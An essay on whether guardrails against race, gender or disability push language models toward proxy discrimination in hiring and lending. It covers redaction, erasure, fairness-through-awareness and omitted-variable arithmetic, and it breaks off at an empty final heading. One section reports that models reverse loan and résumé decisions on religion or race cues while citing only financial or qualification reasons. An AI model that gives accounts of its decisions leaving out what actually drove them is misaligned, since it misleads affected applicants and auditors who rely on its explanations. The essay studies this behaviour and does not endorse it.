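# Whether Refusing to Use Sensitive Attributes Makes Aligned Models Discriminate Through Proxies

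## What it means for a model to refuse a sensitive attribute

Large language models now screen job applications on commercial recruitment platforms. The companies that build these models train them not to judge people by race, gender or disability, and employers can add instructions to the same effect. Sensitive attributes are characteristics like these that should not affect a decision. A guardrail is any training, instruction or filter meant to stop a model from mentioning or using a sensitive attribute. Research on hiring gives a reason to worry about guardrails, because in some cases employers who could no longer see one fact about applicants relied instead on whatever correlated with it. Whether language models do the same depends partly on what "refusing" an attribute means.

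A résumé for a job in information technology can omit the applicant's name and every other direct sign of race or gender but still include the line "Active Member, Morehouse College Alumni Tech Network". Morehouse is a historically Black college, and most of its students are Black. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) gave models résumés like this and asked for a yes-or-no decision on whether to interview the candidate. The résumés differed only in whether they listed a historically Black college (Howard or Morehouse) or a mostly white one of similar standing in the same city (Georgetown or Emory). The open-weight models they tested favoured the candidates from the Black colleges.

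The college line affected the decision even though the file never stated anyone's race. This doesn't show that the guardrail caused the effect, because a model might give the college just as much weight when the file states race. The stronger claim at issue is that hiding or forbidding race increases that weight, which is called substitution. Substitution could hurt either group, and in these files the proxy favoured Black candidates.

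### Five things called refusal

*Bias and Fairness in Large Language Models* (Gallegos, Rossi and colleagues, 2024) sorts methods for reducing bias by where they intervene: in the model's inputs, its training, its computation while it answers, or its finished output. People use "refusing" race in at least five senses, and what happens to the Morehouse line depends on which one is meant.

Redaction deletes the attribute from the text before the model sees it. The idea comes from older systems that used tables, where a lender could drop the gender column. When married couples noticed that the Apple Card gave wives much lower credit limits than their husbands, Goldman Sachs, which managed the card, replied that it did not base decisions on factors like gender. Text has no separate column for the attribute. *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs* (Anthis, Lum and colleagues, 2024) gives the example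 of a sentence saying that Alice grew up in Portugal and so had an easy time in South America. Deleting "Portugal" breaks the grammar, and replacing it with "a country" removes the hint that she went to Brazil. Whoever redacts the résumé must decide whether to remove the college too, even though it is also a qualification.

A model told to ignore race still reads it in the text, so ignoring it is a task the model can do well or badly. Karvonen and Marks tried four such instructions, ranging from a basic reminder of discrimination law to a detailed statement of fairness principles. Christian and Mazor (2026) measured how well models follow this kind of instruction in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*. They compared a model's answers to each case with the same model's answers to a blinded version, which left out race and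 gender and replaced "he" or "she" with "they". They tried three wordings: do not discriminate, ignore race and gender, and answer as you would have if you had not known. Average differences between groups mostly shrank, but with each wording, the answers to individual cases were further from the blinded answers than they were with no instruction.

Alignment training, the stage after pre-training in which developers teach a model to follow instructions and human norms, can discourage a model from bringing up race. An employer does not have to ask for this and cannot easily undo it. But training that rewards or penalises what a model writes is not guaranteed to remove race from the model's judgements. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability* (2026), which covers 29 models and 177 occupations, finds that alignment increases the role of all three attributes.

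Some models also decline to infer or state a person's group, a behavior documented most clearly for speech. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reports that the company trained the model to refuse when a user asks it to guess a speaker's race, religious beliefs, intelligence or criminal history from a recording. For traits that a voice can plausibly reveal, such as an accent, the company trained it to give a hedged answer. The share of correct responses rose from 0.60 in an early version to 0.84 in the released one. OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) records that testers still probed the same category in the voice models of July 2026. Such a score covers only replies to people who asked about a trait, so it doesn't measure whether a speaker's voice alters the model's other answers. OpenAI tested that separately for GPT-4o by putting the same questions in 27 varied voices and in three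 preset ones, and accuracy with the varied voices was slightly but not significantly lower. Similarly, a model might decline to name the Morehouse applicant's race and still give a different answer about the interview because of the college line.

The last method, erasure, works inside the model. A model turns each piece of text into long lists of numbers, its activations, and attributes such as race often correspond to a direction in the space of those numbers. Karvonen and Marks found the direction by averaging the activations for texts about Black and about white people, taking the difference, and rescaling it to a vector *u* of length one. They then computed *b*, the midpoint between the two groups' average positions along *u*. As the model read a résumé, they replaced every activation *v*, at every layer, with

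*v′* = *v* − (⟨*v*, *u*⟩ − *b*) *u*

where ⟨*v*, *u*⟩ is the position of *v* along the direction. Every file thus ends up at the same neutral point on that line, and a parallel edit does the same for gender. Because the edit acts on what the model has computed from the text, it can reach a race that the model inferred from a college, which redaction of names cannot. It removes only the linear part of the information, however. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) describes the usual check on how much is left: train a fresh classifier to recover the attribute from the altered activations, and another to see whether useful information, such as a person's profession, has survived.

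### Mentioning an attribute and using it

A model mentions an attribute when it cites the attribute in its reply, and uses it when the attribute changes the decision. It can do either without the other. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) compares two versions of every application, one that promotes a feature and one that removes or reverses it. If the decision flips in one direction more often than in the other, by more than chance allows, the feature has a causal influence. That influence counts as unmentioned if the model cites the feature as a reason in no more than 30% of the flipped cases. Dismissing religion as "not a factor" counts as mentioning it, but merely repeating a line of the file does not.

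Two versions of one of their loan files had the same finances and differed only in a sentence on the applicant's religious affiliation. Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one and approved the other, citing the debt-to-income ratio both times, once as an insurmountable concern and once as a weakness that good credit outweighed. Over 2,500 applications, the model approved members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, but it cited religion in only 12.4% of the cases where changing the religion changed the decision. Karvonen and Marks had found the same omission in hiring. For 63 résumés, Claude 4 Sonnet reversed its decision when the signals of race or gender changed, but it never acknowledged those signals in its written reasoning.

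This is why the five methods are not interchangeable. Training a model to keep quiet about race, or to decline questions about it, targets whether the model mentions race, and an auditor who reads the model's explanations will see that the training worked. Redaction and erasure are meant to stop the model from using race. An instruction to ignore race has the same aim, but a reader of the output can only confirm that the model no longer mentions it.

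### Proxies and the kinds of discrimination

A proxy is an input correlated with a sensitive attribute, such as a neighbourhood, a name or a hobby. Nearly everything in a résumé fits that definition to some degree, so correlation alone cannot make using an input wrong. Tschantz (2022), in *What is Proxy Discrimination?*, compared existing definitions and concluded that no single one is correct, but two elements matter most.

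Tschantz names them capacity and use. Capacity is how accurately the proxy predicts the attribute, and it can depend on the rest of the file: the language someone speaks at home becomes a much better guide to whether they are an immigrant once one knows the country. Use means that the proxy affects the decision. Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues (2024), in *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination*, illustrate capacity without use by way of face recognition. A photograph will nearly always reveal skin colour to a modern algorithm, but it does not follow that every system working from photographs puts that information to use against anyone. For the résumé, use has a simple measure:

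Pr(interview | Morehouse, rest of file) − Pr(interview | Emory, rest of file)

The proxy effect is the change in the probability of a favourable decision when only the proxy changes. Researchers estimate it with a matched-pair test, in which they submit two applications that differ only in a group cue.

Both conditions must hold for the same piece of information. *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2017) describes a hypothetical bank in a city with two mostly white zip codes and two mostly Black ones. If the bank lends only in the two mostly white zip codes, it is using zip code in place of race. If it lends in one white and one Black zip code, perhaps because both are suburban, zip code still predicts race and decides the loan, but the way the bank divides the zip codes is unrelated to race. The Morehouse result is open to the same doubt because,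 as Karvonen and Marks admit, a college also signals prestige and region. They reply that the preference shrank when they applied the race edit, which they had built from a separate set of synthetic texts. This is good but not conclusive evidence, because the edit relied on names as signals of race, and names can also signal other things, such as class.

Substitution requires more than capacity and use. In Tschantz's terms, a proxy substitutes for an attribute when the model uses the proxy because it is not using the attribute. A model that gives the college line the same weight whether or not the file states race is using a proxy without substituting. To distinguish substitution from mere use, an auditor has to measure the weight on the proxy both with the attribute available and with it withheld. A single matched-pair test on redacted files is not enough, because it covers only the case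 where the attribute is withheld.

Economists distinguish statistical discrimination from discrimination based on dislike. Statistical discrimination is treating a person according to beliefs, accurate or not, about the average of their group, as when an employer rejects an applicant because people from that group have tended to leave the job sooner. Discrimination based on dislike requires no such belief, and the employer would reject the applicant even knowing they were just as good as the others.

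In US law, disparate treatment means treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic, and disparate impact means applying a seemingly neutral rule that puts a group at an unjustified disadvantage. EU law calls these direct and indirect discrimination.

The legal boundary between direct and indirect discrimination matters for guardrails because US and EU law classify proxies differently. Weerts and colleagues report that most American scholars assume a developer avoids disparate treatment by leaving protected characteristics out of the model, unless someone chose the other variables in order to do harm. That leaves disparate impact, which an employer can defend as a business necessity. In the European Union, using a criterion that is "inextricably linked" to a protected characteristic can itself amount to direct discrimination, which has almost no available defence. The EU's Court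 of Justice took that view of pregnancy and sex. Attending a college with mostly Black students is less closely linked to race than pregnancy is to sex, so using it as a criterion would probably count as indirect discrimination.

### Where the hiring analogy stops

The fear of substitution owes much to research on ban-the-box laws, which stop employers from asking about criminal records on application forms. These laws hide an individual signal, meaning a fact about one person that predicts the outcome and is not itself a sensitive attribute. Employers who cannot see who has a record may guess from the applicant's race instead. A guardrail is only partly similar because it hides race itself, and the fear is that the model will use correlates of race, such as the applicant's college, neighbourhood or name.

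Withholding criminal records from an employer removes different information than withholding race from a model. Without criminal records, an employer cannot tell which Black applicants have one, and those with clean records cannot show it. A model that does not receive race still has all the individual information in the file. If race adds nothing to the prediction beyond that information, there is no statistical reason for the model to use a proxy for race.

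Anonymous applications, in which employers read files stripped of names and other group cues, are the closer human parallel because they hide the attribute itself. They correspond to redaction, though, while an instruction to ignore race corresponds to ordinary anti-discrimination law, under which an employer can see an applicant's race but must decide as if it made no difference. Findings on anonymous hiring therefore apply most directly to a model that never receives the name, and much less to one that sees the name but is told to disregard it.

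## Four answers and the points on which they part

Economists' work on ban-the-box laws suggests that a guardrail could push a model towards proxies. Defenders of blinding reply that blinding works when it is complete. Many computer scientists think a fair decision-maker has to see the attribute in order to correct for it. A fourth possibility is that models rely on proxies for reasons unrelated to guardrails. Most of these arguments concern employers, insurers or older statistical software, so applying them to a language model requires a further inference.

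### Substitution

The economic argument depends on groups having different rates of criminal records. Agan and Starr (2016), in *Ban the Box, Criminal Records, and Statistical Discrimination*, cite an estimate that 25% of Black Americans have a felony conviction, compared with 6% of other Americans. An employer who believes something like this but cannot ask about convictions has a reason to use race to guess who has one.

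One objection is that ban-the-box laws only delay the question about criminal records. An employer may check after the first interview in New Jersey and after a conditional job offer in New York City. Agan and Starr answer that statistical discrimination requires only that the information be costly to get. An employer would rather not pay to interview a candidate who is likely to fail the background check, and may use race to guess who will fail. Using race this way is illegal, but they note that the law against it is hard to enforce.

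Doleac and Hansen (2016), in *Does “ban the box” help or hurt low-skilled workers?*, add that the laws do not change employers' reason for avoiding applicants with criminal records, who are still less ready for work on average. In their view, advocates of these laws wrongly assume that employers who lack information will think the best of everyone. They conclude that more information about individuals helps the strongest candidates, who can then prove that the generalisation does not fit them.

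Prince and Schwarcz (2020), in *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data*, extend the argument to machines, where nobody has to guess. A predictive system searches its data for whatever correlates with the outcome, without a theory of why. If the law bars it from using a trait that predicts the outcome, the system finds the trait's correlates, and if the law also bars the obvious correlates, it finds "less intuitive proxies". Their example is a life insurer whose system charges more to members of a Facebook group that campaigns for African Americans to have better access to tests for BRCA variants, which strongly predict certain cancers. The insurer has no genetic data, but membership predicts claims because people in the group are more likely to have a family history of these cancers.

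Membership in the group also correlates with race, yet Prince and Schwarcz doubt that the insurer is using it in place of race. They would test this by adding the suspected trait to the model and checking whether the proxy still predicts anything. Group membership would probably add nothing to a model that already included genetic risk, but it would probably predict claims as well as before in a model that included race. They therefore call proxy discrimination by AI "virtually inevitable" only for traits whose predictive information no permitted variable captures more directly.

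Race probably does not meet this condition in a detailed résumé. Language models also differ from the systems Prince and Schwarcz had in mind, which learn from records of the outcome they predict. A language model does not retrain when it receives a redacted résumé, so it cannot search for new correlates. It could still substitute proxies for race if it inferred the applicant's race as it read, much as an employer might, or if alignment training had already taught it to rely on other cues.

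### Real blinding

Much anti-discrimination law tries to stop people from being judged by their group by keeping the group out of the decision. Legal scholars call this principle anti-classification. Ruf and Detyniecki (2020) reject it in *Active Fairness Instead of Unawareness*, but they find it in the European Union's data protection rules, which forbid companies to store or process sensitive attributes for many purposes. For the United States, Agan and Starr cite *City of Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart* (1978), in which the Supreme Court held that an employer could not base pension terms on the prediction that women live longer, even though the prediction was sound. Someone who accepts this principle will not count lost accuracy as an objection to hiding race.

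Christian and Mazor defend blinding on psychological grounds. They agree that more information usually improves decisions, but argue that fairness sometimes requires ignorance, as with blindfolded Justice or John Rawls's "veil of ignorance", a thought experiment in which people choose principles of justice without knowing their own ethnicity, gender or talents. In practice the decision-maker often already knows the fact and has to imagine not knowing it. In research on hindsight bias, people who have learned something cannot accurately reconstruct what they would have thought without it, even when researchers warn them or pay them to try. Someone who is told to disregard an applicant's race can therefore only estimate their own bias and correct for it, and may correct too much or too little.

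Unlike a person, a model can send a redacted version of the file to a fresh copy of itself and read the answer. Information left out of the redacted file cannot affect the copy's decision. If the original model then overrides the copy, an auditor can see that it had the blinded answer when it did so.

Defenders of blinding can also use this argument to answer the economists, since ban-the-box laws hid the criminal record but left the applicant's name on the form. *Private Again* (2026), a law paper on AI agents that restore buyers' anonymity, similarly replies to Prince and Schwarcz that their mechanism "presupposes the presence of proxies". A retailer that receives no location, spending history or family medical history has nothing to build a proxy from.

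Buying something anonymously is much easier than applying for a job anonymously, because an application consists of information about the applicant. Blinding can also cover proxies for the attribute, and *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (2026) offers a framework for detecting and reducing proxy capacity. But removing proxies such as the applicant's college also removes qualifications, and Anthis and colleagues doubt that there is a natural place to stop. They note that many nouns in German and Spanish reveal gender, and that people in groups of lower social status tend to use more first-person pronouns.

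### Awareness

Suppose a company that used to underpay women trains a system on its past starting salaries. Ruf and Detyniecki use this case to argue that deleting gender from the data does not fix the problem. Hobbies can reveal gender, and so can the age at which someone started university in a country where only men must do military service. Without a record of gender, the company will also struggle to check whether its system is still underpaying women. Ruf and Detyniecki recommend collecting sensitive attributes and using them openly to find and correct unequal results.

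Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, had made the same objection to what they called "fairness through blindness": months of online activity can encode a person's group many times over, so deleting one field hides little. The "awareness" in their title, however, is not simply seeing the attribute. It means knowing which people are similar for the task at hand. They assume a measure *d*(*x*, *y*), from 0 to 1, of how much two people differ in ways that matter to the decision, and they require that

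*D*(*M*(*x*), *M*(*y*)) ≤ *d*(*x*, *y*)

where *M*(*x*) gives the probability of each outcome for person *x*, and *D* is the distance between two such sets of probabilities. For a yes-or-no decision about an interview, two applicants who differ by 0.1 may have chances that differ by at most 10 percentage points. Group membership matters when someone has to construct *d*. Dwork and colleagues think machine learning can help to compare people within a group, but that comparing people across groups may need human insight and knowledge of the field.

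*Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2019) uses college admissions to show why comparisons across groups are difficult. In its example, teachers write weaker recommendation letters for students of one race. Only an algorithm that sees race can discover that these students earn better college grades than their letters suggest, and raise its predictions for them. An algorithm that cannot see race has to read the same letter the same way for everyone, so it passes on the teachers' bias. The paper acknowledges that anti-discrimination law often tries to prevent this use of race. *Algorithmic Fairness* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2018) argues that a concern for fairness should not change how a school predicts performance. The school should address fairness when it uses the predictions, for example by setting a different admission threshold for each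 group.

Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017), in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, examine systems that are trained with data on gender but make decisions without it. In their invented example, an employer has always hired on work experience alone. Men have more experience on average, and women have longer hair. A system that must select men and women at equal rates without using gender favors long hair. It rejects experienced women with short hair and selects less experienced men with long hair. With a separate threshold for each gender, the employer could have hired the most experienced candidates of each gender.

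This result depended on the demand for equal hiring rates as well as on hiding gender. Without that demand, experience would have predicted the employer's decisions, and hair length would not have improved the prediction. Alignment training may put a language model under both pressures if it discourages the model from using race and also rewards answers that seem fair to disadvantaged groups. That is one possible explanation for a preference for applicants from historically Black colleges.

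In *Aligned but Blind*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) propose that a language model's learned safeguards switch on only when its activations represent the input as being about race. Aligned models tend to represent an ambiguous word such as "black" as a colour, so the safeguards stay off and don't block the stereotype. Sun and colleagues compare this to people who avoid mentioning race so as not to seem biased. They recommend strengthening the model's representation of race rather than erasing it. Their evidence comes from word associations, so it applies to decisions about job applicants only by analogy.

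### No shift

A model may use a proxy without substituting it for a sensitive attribute. Wu and Xiao (2026), in *Language Models Give Group-Linked Fields the Wrong Weight*, suggest that when a field runs from level 1 to level 4, a model may treat a higher level as a sign of greater need. If one group tends to have higher levels, the model will treat the groups differently "without knowing anything about the group". It would not be using the field in place of race, so showing it the person's race would give it no reason to use the field less.

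Wu and Xiao never showed the models race, so they did not test whether showing it would change the weight the models gave other fields. The claim that guardrails make no difference goes beyond their argument. It must also account for the fact that models can often infer personal characteristics from ordinary text, as Anthis and colleagues point out. This ability is consistent with either view, because a model that can infer race can make up for a missing label, but it may also have been relying on the same cues when the label was there.

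Their argument also makes changed decisions harder to interpret. They describe two patients with similar clinical measurements but different neighbourhoods and insurers, one of whom works in a dusty job. If changing those details changes which patient a model puts first, the model may be overreacting to them or making good use of information about health. Nobody can tell which without knowing how well the details predict illness.

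### What each answer predicts

The four answers make different predictions about employers, about models and about remedies.

| | Substitution | Real blinding | Awareness | No shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Employers who lost information** | Relied more on its correlates | Did so only where group cues stayed visible | Could no longer correct for a group's disadvantages | May be a poor guide to models |
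| **Recovering the group after redaction** | Models can do it | Thorough redaction prevents it | Models can do it, so redaction hides little | Matters little |
| **Weight on proxies, compared with what they predict** | Rises with what they reveal about the missing fact | Too high only while the cues remain | Wrong where the same fact means different things in different groups | Too high with or without a guardrail |
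| **Effect of alignment training** | More weight on proxies | Unreliable, since the model still sees the attribute | More bias where the model fails to register race | Little change |
| **Best remedy** | More individual signals | Full redaction or a blinded copy | Open use of the attribute | Clearer display of fields, and checks against evidence |

A wider racial gap after ban-the-box laws would support the economists' view but wouldn't refute the case for blinding, since employers could still see names. Anonymous applications are a better test of blinding. The gap should shrink if complete hiding works and persist if employers can infer an applicant's group from other details. It could also grow if some employers had been making allowances for applicants from disadvantaged groups and could no longer identify them.

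A model that can infer a person's group from the information left after redaction may still not use it. It is more informative to see whether the weight the model gives a proxy changes with how well the proxy predicts. An employer who uses a neighbourhood to guess at a missing fact should rely on it more when it is a better guide. A model could give the proxy too much weight and still fit this account, because employers can hold exaggerated beliefs about groups. But if it gave a field the same weight whether the field predicted a great deal or nothing, it would not be making the inference that the economists describe.

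Alignment training could increase bias under both the substitution account and Sun and colleagues' account. Stating the applicant's race in the file would help to tell the two apart. On the substitution account, a model trained not to use race would still have a reason to use the college line as a proxy. On Sun and colleagues' account, the safeguards failed to activate, so stating the applicant's race should activate them and make the college line matter less.

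Training might also lead a model to discard information about the person, which none of the four answers predicts. In *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models*, Arnold, Calvo and colleagues (2026) asked models how much to trust a person's report, and varied the description of that person. A model can avoid using race by ignoring only the description, or by ignoring the report as well. In the most lopsided case, a model treated the report as worthless 46% of the time when the description said the person was Black and 9% of the time when it said white. A hiring model that behaved like this might give proxies less weight and still harm Black applicants, because it would also disregard their qualifications.

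The camps' remedies overlap more than the table shows. Prince and Schwarcz, who expect substitution, would have firms collect data on group membership and use models that isolate what the permitted variables predict on their own. But experiments cannot settle the whole dispute over remedies, because the two sides measure success differently. Christian and Mazor judge a decision by how closely it matches the one the model would have made without seeing the sensitive attribute. Kleinberg and colleagues would consider that blind decision the unfair one in the example of the teachers' letters.

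## When hiding one fact shifts weight onto others

The economists predict that a decision-maker who loses one fact will rely more on facts correlated with it. Statistics has an exact version of this prediction for scores fitted to past outcomes by linear regression, where each fact about a person adds or subtracts a fixed number of points. Removing a fact and refitting the score shifts weight onto the remaining facts, by an amount that can be calculated. Statisticians call this omitted-variable bias. The same calculation gives the effect on the gap between groups, which is often in the opposite direction.

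### The omitted-variable result

Suppose the score that best predicts the outcome is

*S* = *a* + *bP* + *cA*

where *A* is 1 for members of a group and 0 for everyone else, and *P* is 1 for people who live in neighbourhood N and 0 for people who live elsewhere. Address also predicts membership. If the group's share of the population is *m* outside N and *m* + *d* inside it, the best guess at *A* from the address alone is *m* + *dP*. A regression that no longer has *A* puts this guess in its place:

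*S* = (*a* + *cm*) + (*b* + *cd*)*P*

The weight on the neighbourhood changes by *c* times *d*, so it stays the same if either number is zero. This happens when membership adds nothing to the prediction once the other facts are known, or when the address gives no information about membership.

Suppose group membership lowers a person's score by 10 points and living in neighbourhood N has no separate effect, so *c* is −10 and *b* is 0. Half of all people live in N. The group makes up 70% of people there and 20% elsewhere, so *d* is 0.5. After the model is refitted without group membership, living in N lowers the score by 5 points. People outside the group who live in N lose those 5 points too, although nothing about them predicts a worse outcome.

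Members, meanwhile, now score only about 2.5 points below non-members on average, down from 10. The remaining gap comes entirely from the address. About 78% of members live in N, against 27% of non-members, and living there lowers a score by 5 points. The fraction of the original gap that remains, about 0.25, is the *R*² of membership on neighbourhood, a measure of recoverability that gives the share of the variation in membership that the address accounts for.

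The rule holds for any number of remaining fields. Write *g* for the part of the group gap that those fields produced at their original weights:

gap with *A* in the score = *g* + *c*

gap after dropping *A* and refitting = *g* + *cR*²

*R*² cannot exceed 1, so the proxies can never restore more than the original penalty on group membership. Substitution therefore does not imply a wider gap between groups. An auditor who finds a new penalty on neighbourhood after redaction has evidence of substitution, but does not yet know whether the group as a whole gained or lost.

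*Equal Protection Under Algorithms* (Yang and Dobbie, 2020) gives an example where the proxy also helps predict the outcome in its own right. In a hypothetical group of 50 Black and 50 white defendants awaiting trial, 80% of the Black defendants and 30% of the white defendants have a criminal record. A score that predicts the risk of missing a court date adds 54.1 percentage points for a record and 33.0 for being Black. Without race, the score adds 70.7 points for a record. The gap in average predicted risk between Black and white defendants still falls, from 60 points to 35. About 27 of those 35 points come from the record's own predictive value, and the other 8 come from the weight added to the record by removing race.

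How much weight shifts onto other inputs depends on how much the excluded attribute added to the prediction, which varies between systems. Yang and Dobbie surveyed eight widely used risk tools in American criminal justice and found that none uses race as an input and three also exclude some of its correlates. Virginia's sentencing commission found race highly predictive of reoffending but excluded it on the grounds that it was standing in for poverty, poor schools and other things the commission could not measure. Researchers who developed a tool that predicts violence among psychiatric patients reported that versions without race were only trivially less accurate.

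In the second case, there may have been nothing to substitute, but accuracy would also hold up if the remaining fields already recovered race almost perfectly and took over its whole weight. Only comparing the weights before and after hiding race can distinguish these explanations.

The added weight can also be hard to find when there are many fields. In *Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models*, Yeom, Datta and Fredrikson (2018) treat part of a score as a proxy when it correlates strongly with the attribute and accounts for a large share of the score's variation. They show that two fields combined can meet both conditions even when neither does alone. One field may influence the score heavily but correlate weakly with the attribute, while the other correlates strongly but has little influence. An auditor who checks neighbourhood, college and hobbies one at a time could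 therefore clear each of them and miss the proxy they form together.

More data can weaken this effect or strengthen it. A direct measure of whatever the attribute was standing in for brings *c* closer to zero, but additional fields also make membership easier to predict. Prince and Schwarcz acknowledge that a system that had used race to predict past imprisonment might use new data to build a better predictor that doesn't need race, or to target race more precisely.

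### Hiding a criminal record

Ban-the-box laws follow the same arithmetic with the roles exchanged: the hidden fact is the criminal record, and the proxy is the group.

Suppose employers can see whether applicants have a record, and they call back 14% of those without one and 8% of those with one, whichever group they belong to. If 30% of the first group and 10% of the second have records, the groups' average callback rates are 12.2% and 13.4%. The first group's average is lower because a larger share of its applicants have records.

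Suppose employers can no longer see records, but they know the true rates and call back each applicant at the average rate for the applicant's group. A record used to lower an applicant's callback rate by 6 points, and the groups' record rates differ by 0.2, so being in the first group now lowers it by 1.2 points. Hiding the records has left both groups' average callback rates unchanged but created a gap between applicants who are identical except for their group.

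Average callback rates do change if employers misjudge how common records are in a group. If they believe that 60% of the first group have records, they will call back only 10.4% of its members.

| | Records visible | Records hidden, accurate beliefs | Records hidden, employers believe 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First group, no record** | 14% | 12.2% | 10.4% |
| **First group, record** | 8% | 12.2% | 10.4% |
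| **First group, average** | 12.2% | 12.2% | 10.4% |
| **Second group, no record** | 14% | 13.4% | 13.4% |
| **Second group, record** | 8% | 13.4% | 13.4% |
| **Second group, average** | 13.4% | 13.4% | 13.4% |

Even with the exaggerated belief, people in the first group who have a record do better than they did when employers could see it. But the chances of people in that group without a record drop from 14% to 10.4%. Doleac and Hansen had these people in mind when they argued that information helps the strongest candidates.

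Economists have only recently begun to study the right-hand column closely. *Recent Contributions to Theories of Discrimination* (2022), a survey, notes that the older models it covers generally assume employers' beliefs are correct. Escudé, Onuchic and colleagues (2025), in *Misperception and informativeness in statistical discrimination*, drop that assumption and ask how better information about workers' skills changes a group's average pay. They split the change into two parts. Better information lets employers match workers to suitable tasks, which never lowers average pay. It also makes them rely less on their prior beliefs, which helps a group they underestimated and hurts one they overestimated.

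Hiding information reverses both parts. The callback example has no matching of workers to tasks, so the whole fall from 12.2% to 10.4% comes from employers' mistaken belief. Showing them the records would undo that fall. Agan and Starr think similar exaggerated beliefs best explain their findings on real employers.

The unchanged averages in the middle column also depend on the assumption that callbacks fall in proportion to the chance that an applicant has a record. Suppose instead that an employer interviews anyone whose chance of having a record is below 20%. When records are visible, the employer interviews 70% of the first group and 90% of the second. When records are hidden, the employer interviews nobody in the first group, whose risk is 30%, and everyone in the second, whose risk is 10%. The gap between the groups grows from 20 points to 100, even though the employer's beliefs are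 accurate. If records were hidden and the cutoff were 40%, the employer would interview everyone and the gap would vanish. Researchers usually ask language models a yes-or-no question about whether to interview a candidate, and the answers may well behave more like a cutoff than like a score.

### When hiding the attribute widens the gap

Refitting a linear score without the attribute removes the fraction 1 − *R*² of whatever group membership contributed. The group gains if that contribution was a penalty and loses if it was an allowance, which is the case defenders of awareness have in mind.

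The formula applies to Kleinberg and colleagues' example of the biased teachers. Suppose two groups of students are equally able, but in their letters teachers rate one group 8 points too low and are otherwise accurate. A score that includes membership adds the 8 points back, leaving no gap between the groups. If the remaining fields, including the letter, predict membership with an *R*² of 0.25, as the neighbourhood did, a score refitted without membership restores only 2 of the 8 points, and the underrated students end up 6 points behind. Substitution helps these students, but it recovers too little of the correction.

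The attribute can also change what another fact means. Suppose one applicant in ten comes from a country with compulsory military service, and 40% of these applicants have a two-year gap in their résumés, compared with 10% of everyone else. For everyone else, the gap predicts performance 10 points lower. For applicants from that country, who may have been in the army, it predicts no difference. A score that uses country of origin penalizes the gap only for the other applicants, so it rates the smaller group 1 point higher on average. Without country of origin, the score must apply the same penalty to everyone with a gap. Since about 69% of the people with a gap are from the larger group, that penalty is roughly 6.9 points, and the smaller group goes from 1 point ahead to about 2.1 behind on average.

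*Repairing without Retraining* (2019) reports a simulation with a similar structure. The outcome depended mainly on whether two inputs matched, and both inputs were related to group membership. Deleting one of them and refitting the model raised the measured discrimination from 14.0% to 24.8%. The deleted input was a proxy rather than the sensitive attribute, so the result applies most directly to redactors who remove the college as well as the name. It shows that removing group information one field at a time can increase discrimination when the outcome depends on the fields in combination.

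A decision-maker may also make an allowance for a group simply because it has noticed the group, without having learned to do so from outcome data. People who are anxious not to discriminate sometimes do this. Sun and colleagues propose that a model's safeguards switch on only when it registers race, which would have the same effect. Hiding the attribute then removes the allowance and leaves any bias in the other fields uncorrected. The proxies restore part of the allowance only if the decision-maker still recognises the group from them.

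### Keeping the attribute in order to remove its influence

Pope and Sydnor (2011), in *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models*, proposed a way to drop the attribute without shifting its weight onto the proxies. The analyst first fits the scoring model with the attribute included, so that each of the other fields is weighted only for its own predictive value. To score people, the analyst keeps all the fitted weights but gives everyone the population average for the attribute.

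In the neighbourhood example, a model fitted with membership included has a weight of −10 on membership and 0 on the address. The group is 45% of the population, so everyone gets a membership value of 0.45 and loses 4.5 points. With a starting score of 100, the three scoring methods compare as follows.

| | Membership in the score | Membership dropped, score refitted | Membership held at its average |
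|---|---|---|---|
| **Member living in N** | 90 | 93 | 95.5 |
| **Member living elsewhere** | 90 | 98 | 95.5 |
| **Non-member living in N** | 100 | 93 | 95.5 |
| **Non-member living elsewhere** | 100 | 98 | 95.5 |
| **Group gap** | 10 | about 2.5 | 0 |

Everybody ends up with the same score because the address predicted only membership. If living in N had lowered the score by 3 points for some other reason, the method would have kept those 3 points, whereas the refitted score would have subtracted 8. This is its advantage over deleting every suspicious field, which discards the legitimate 3 points along with the 5. Pope and Sydnor demonstrated the method on data from an American programme that predicts which unemployed people are likely to run out of benefits.

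When Yang and Dobbie applied the method to their imaginary defendants, the gap in average predicted risk was 27 points, compared with 35 when race was left out. They also tested it on data from New York City's pretrial system and found that it would substantially reduce the number of Black defendants detained, compared with commonly used algorithms. A gap remains in both cases because Black defendants more often have records and the method still counts those records.

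The method does not solve the separate problem of whether the records should count. Prince and Schwarcz, who recommend it, cite a warning from Altenburger and Ho that it may be unsuitable where a disparity comes from bias in the data. In the example of the teachers' letters, fitting with membership finds the 8-point allowance, but averaging then spreads it evenly over all students, so no student's letter is corrected relative to anyone else's. The underrated group ends up the full 8 points behind, which is worse than the 6 points it lost when the analyst dropped membership.

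Yang and Dobbie offer a variant that fits the score on white defendants alone, then applies it to everyone. In their example, a record then adds 66.6 points. If biased policing has distorted Black defendants' records, white defendants' data should give a cleaner estimate of how much a genuine record matters. But the score still uses Black defendants' own records, distorted or not. Yang and Dobbie concede that they know of no systematic way to adjust for such errors other than finding better measures.

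The legal position is unsettled too. To stop race from affecting the score, the analyst has to collect data on race and use it to fit the model. Prince and Schwarcz can imagine a constitutional challenge to any law that required this, and they worry that a firm that learns how well a protected trait predicts its costs might be tempted to discriminate on purpose. Yang and Dobbie reply that two people who differ only in race receive the same score, as the principle of treating people as individuals requires. Their argument seems stronger when an outsider can inspect the score, because the equal treatment is then easy to check.

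### What applicants do in response

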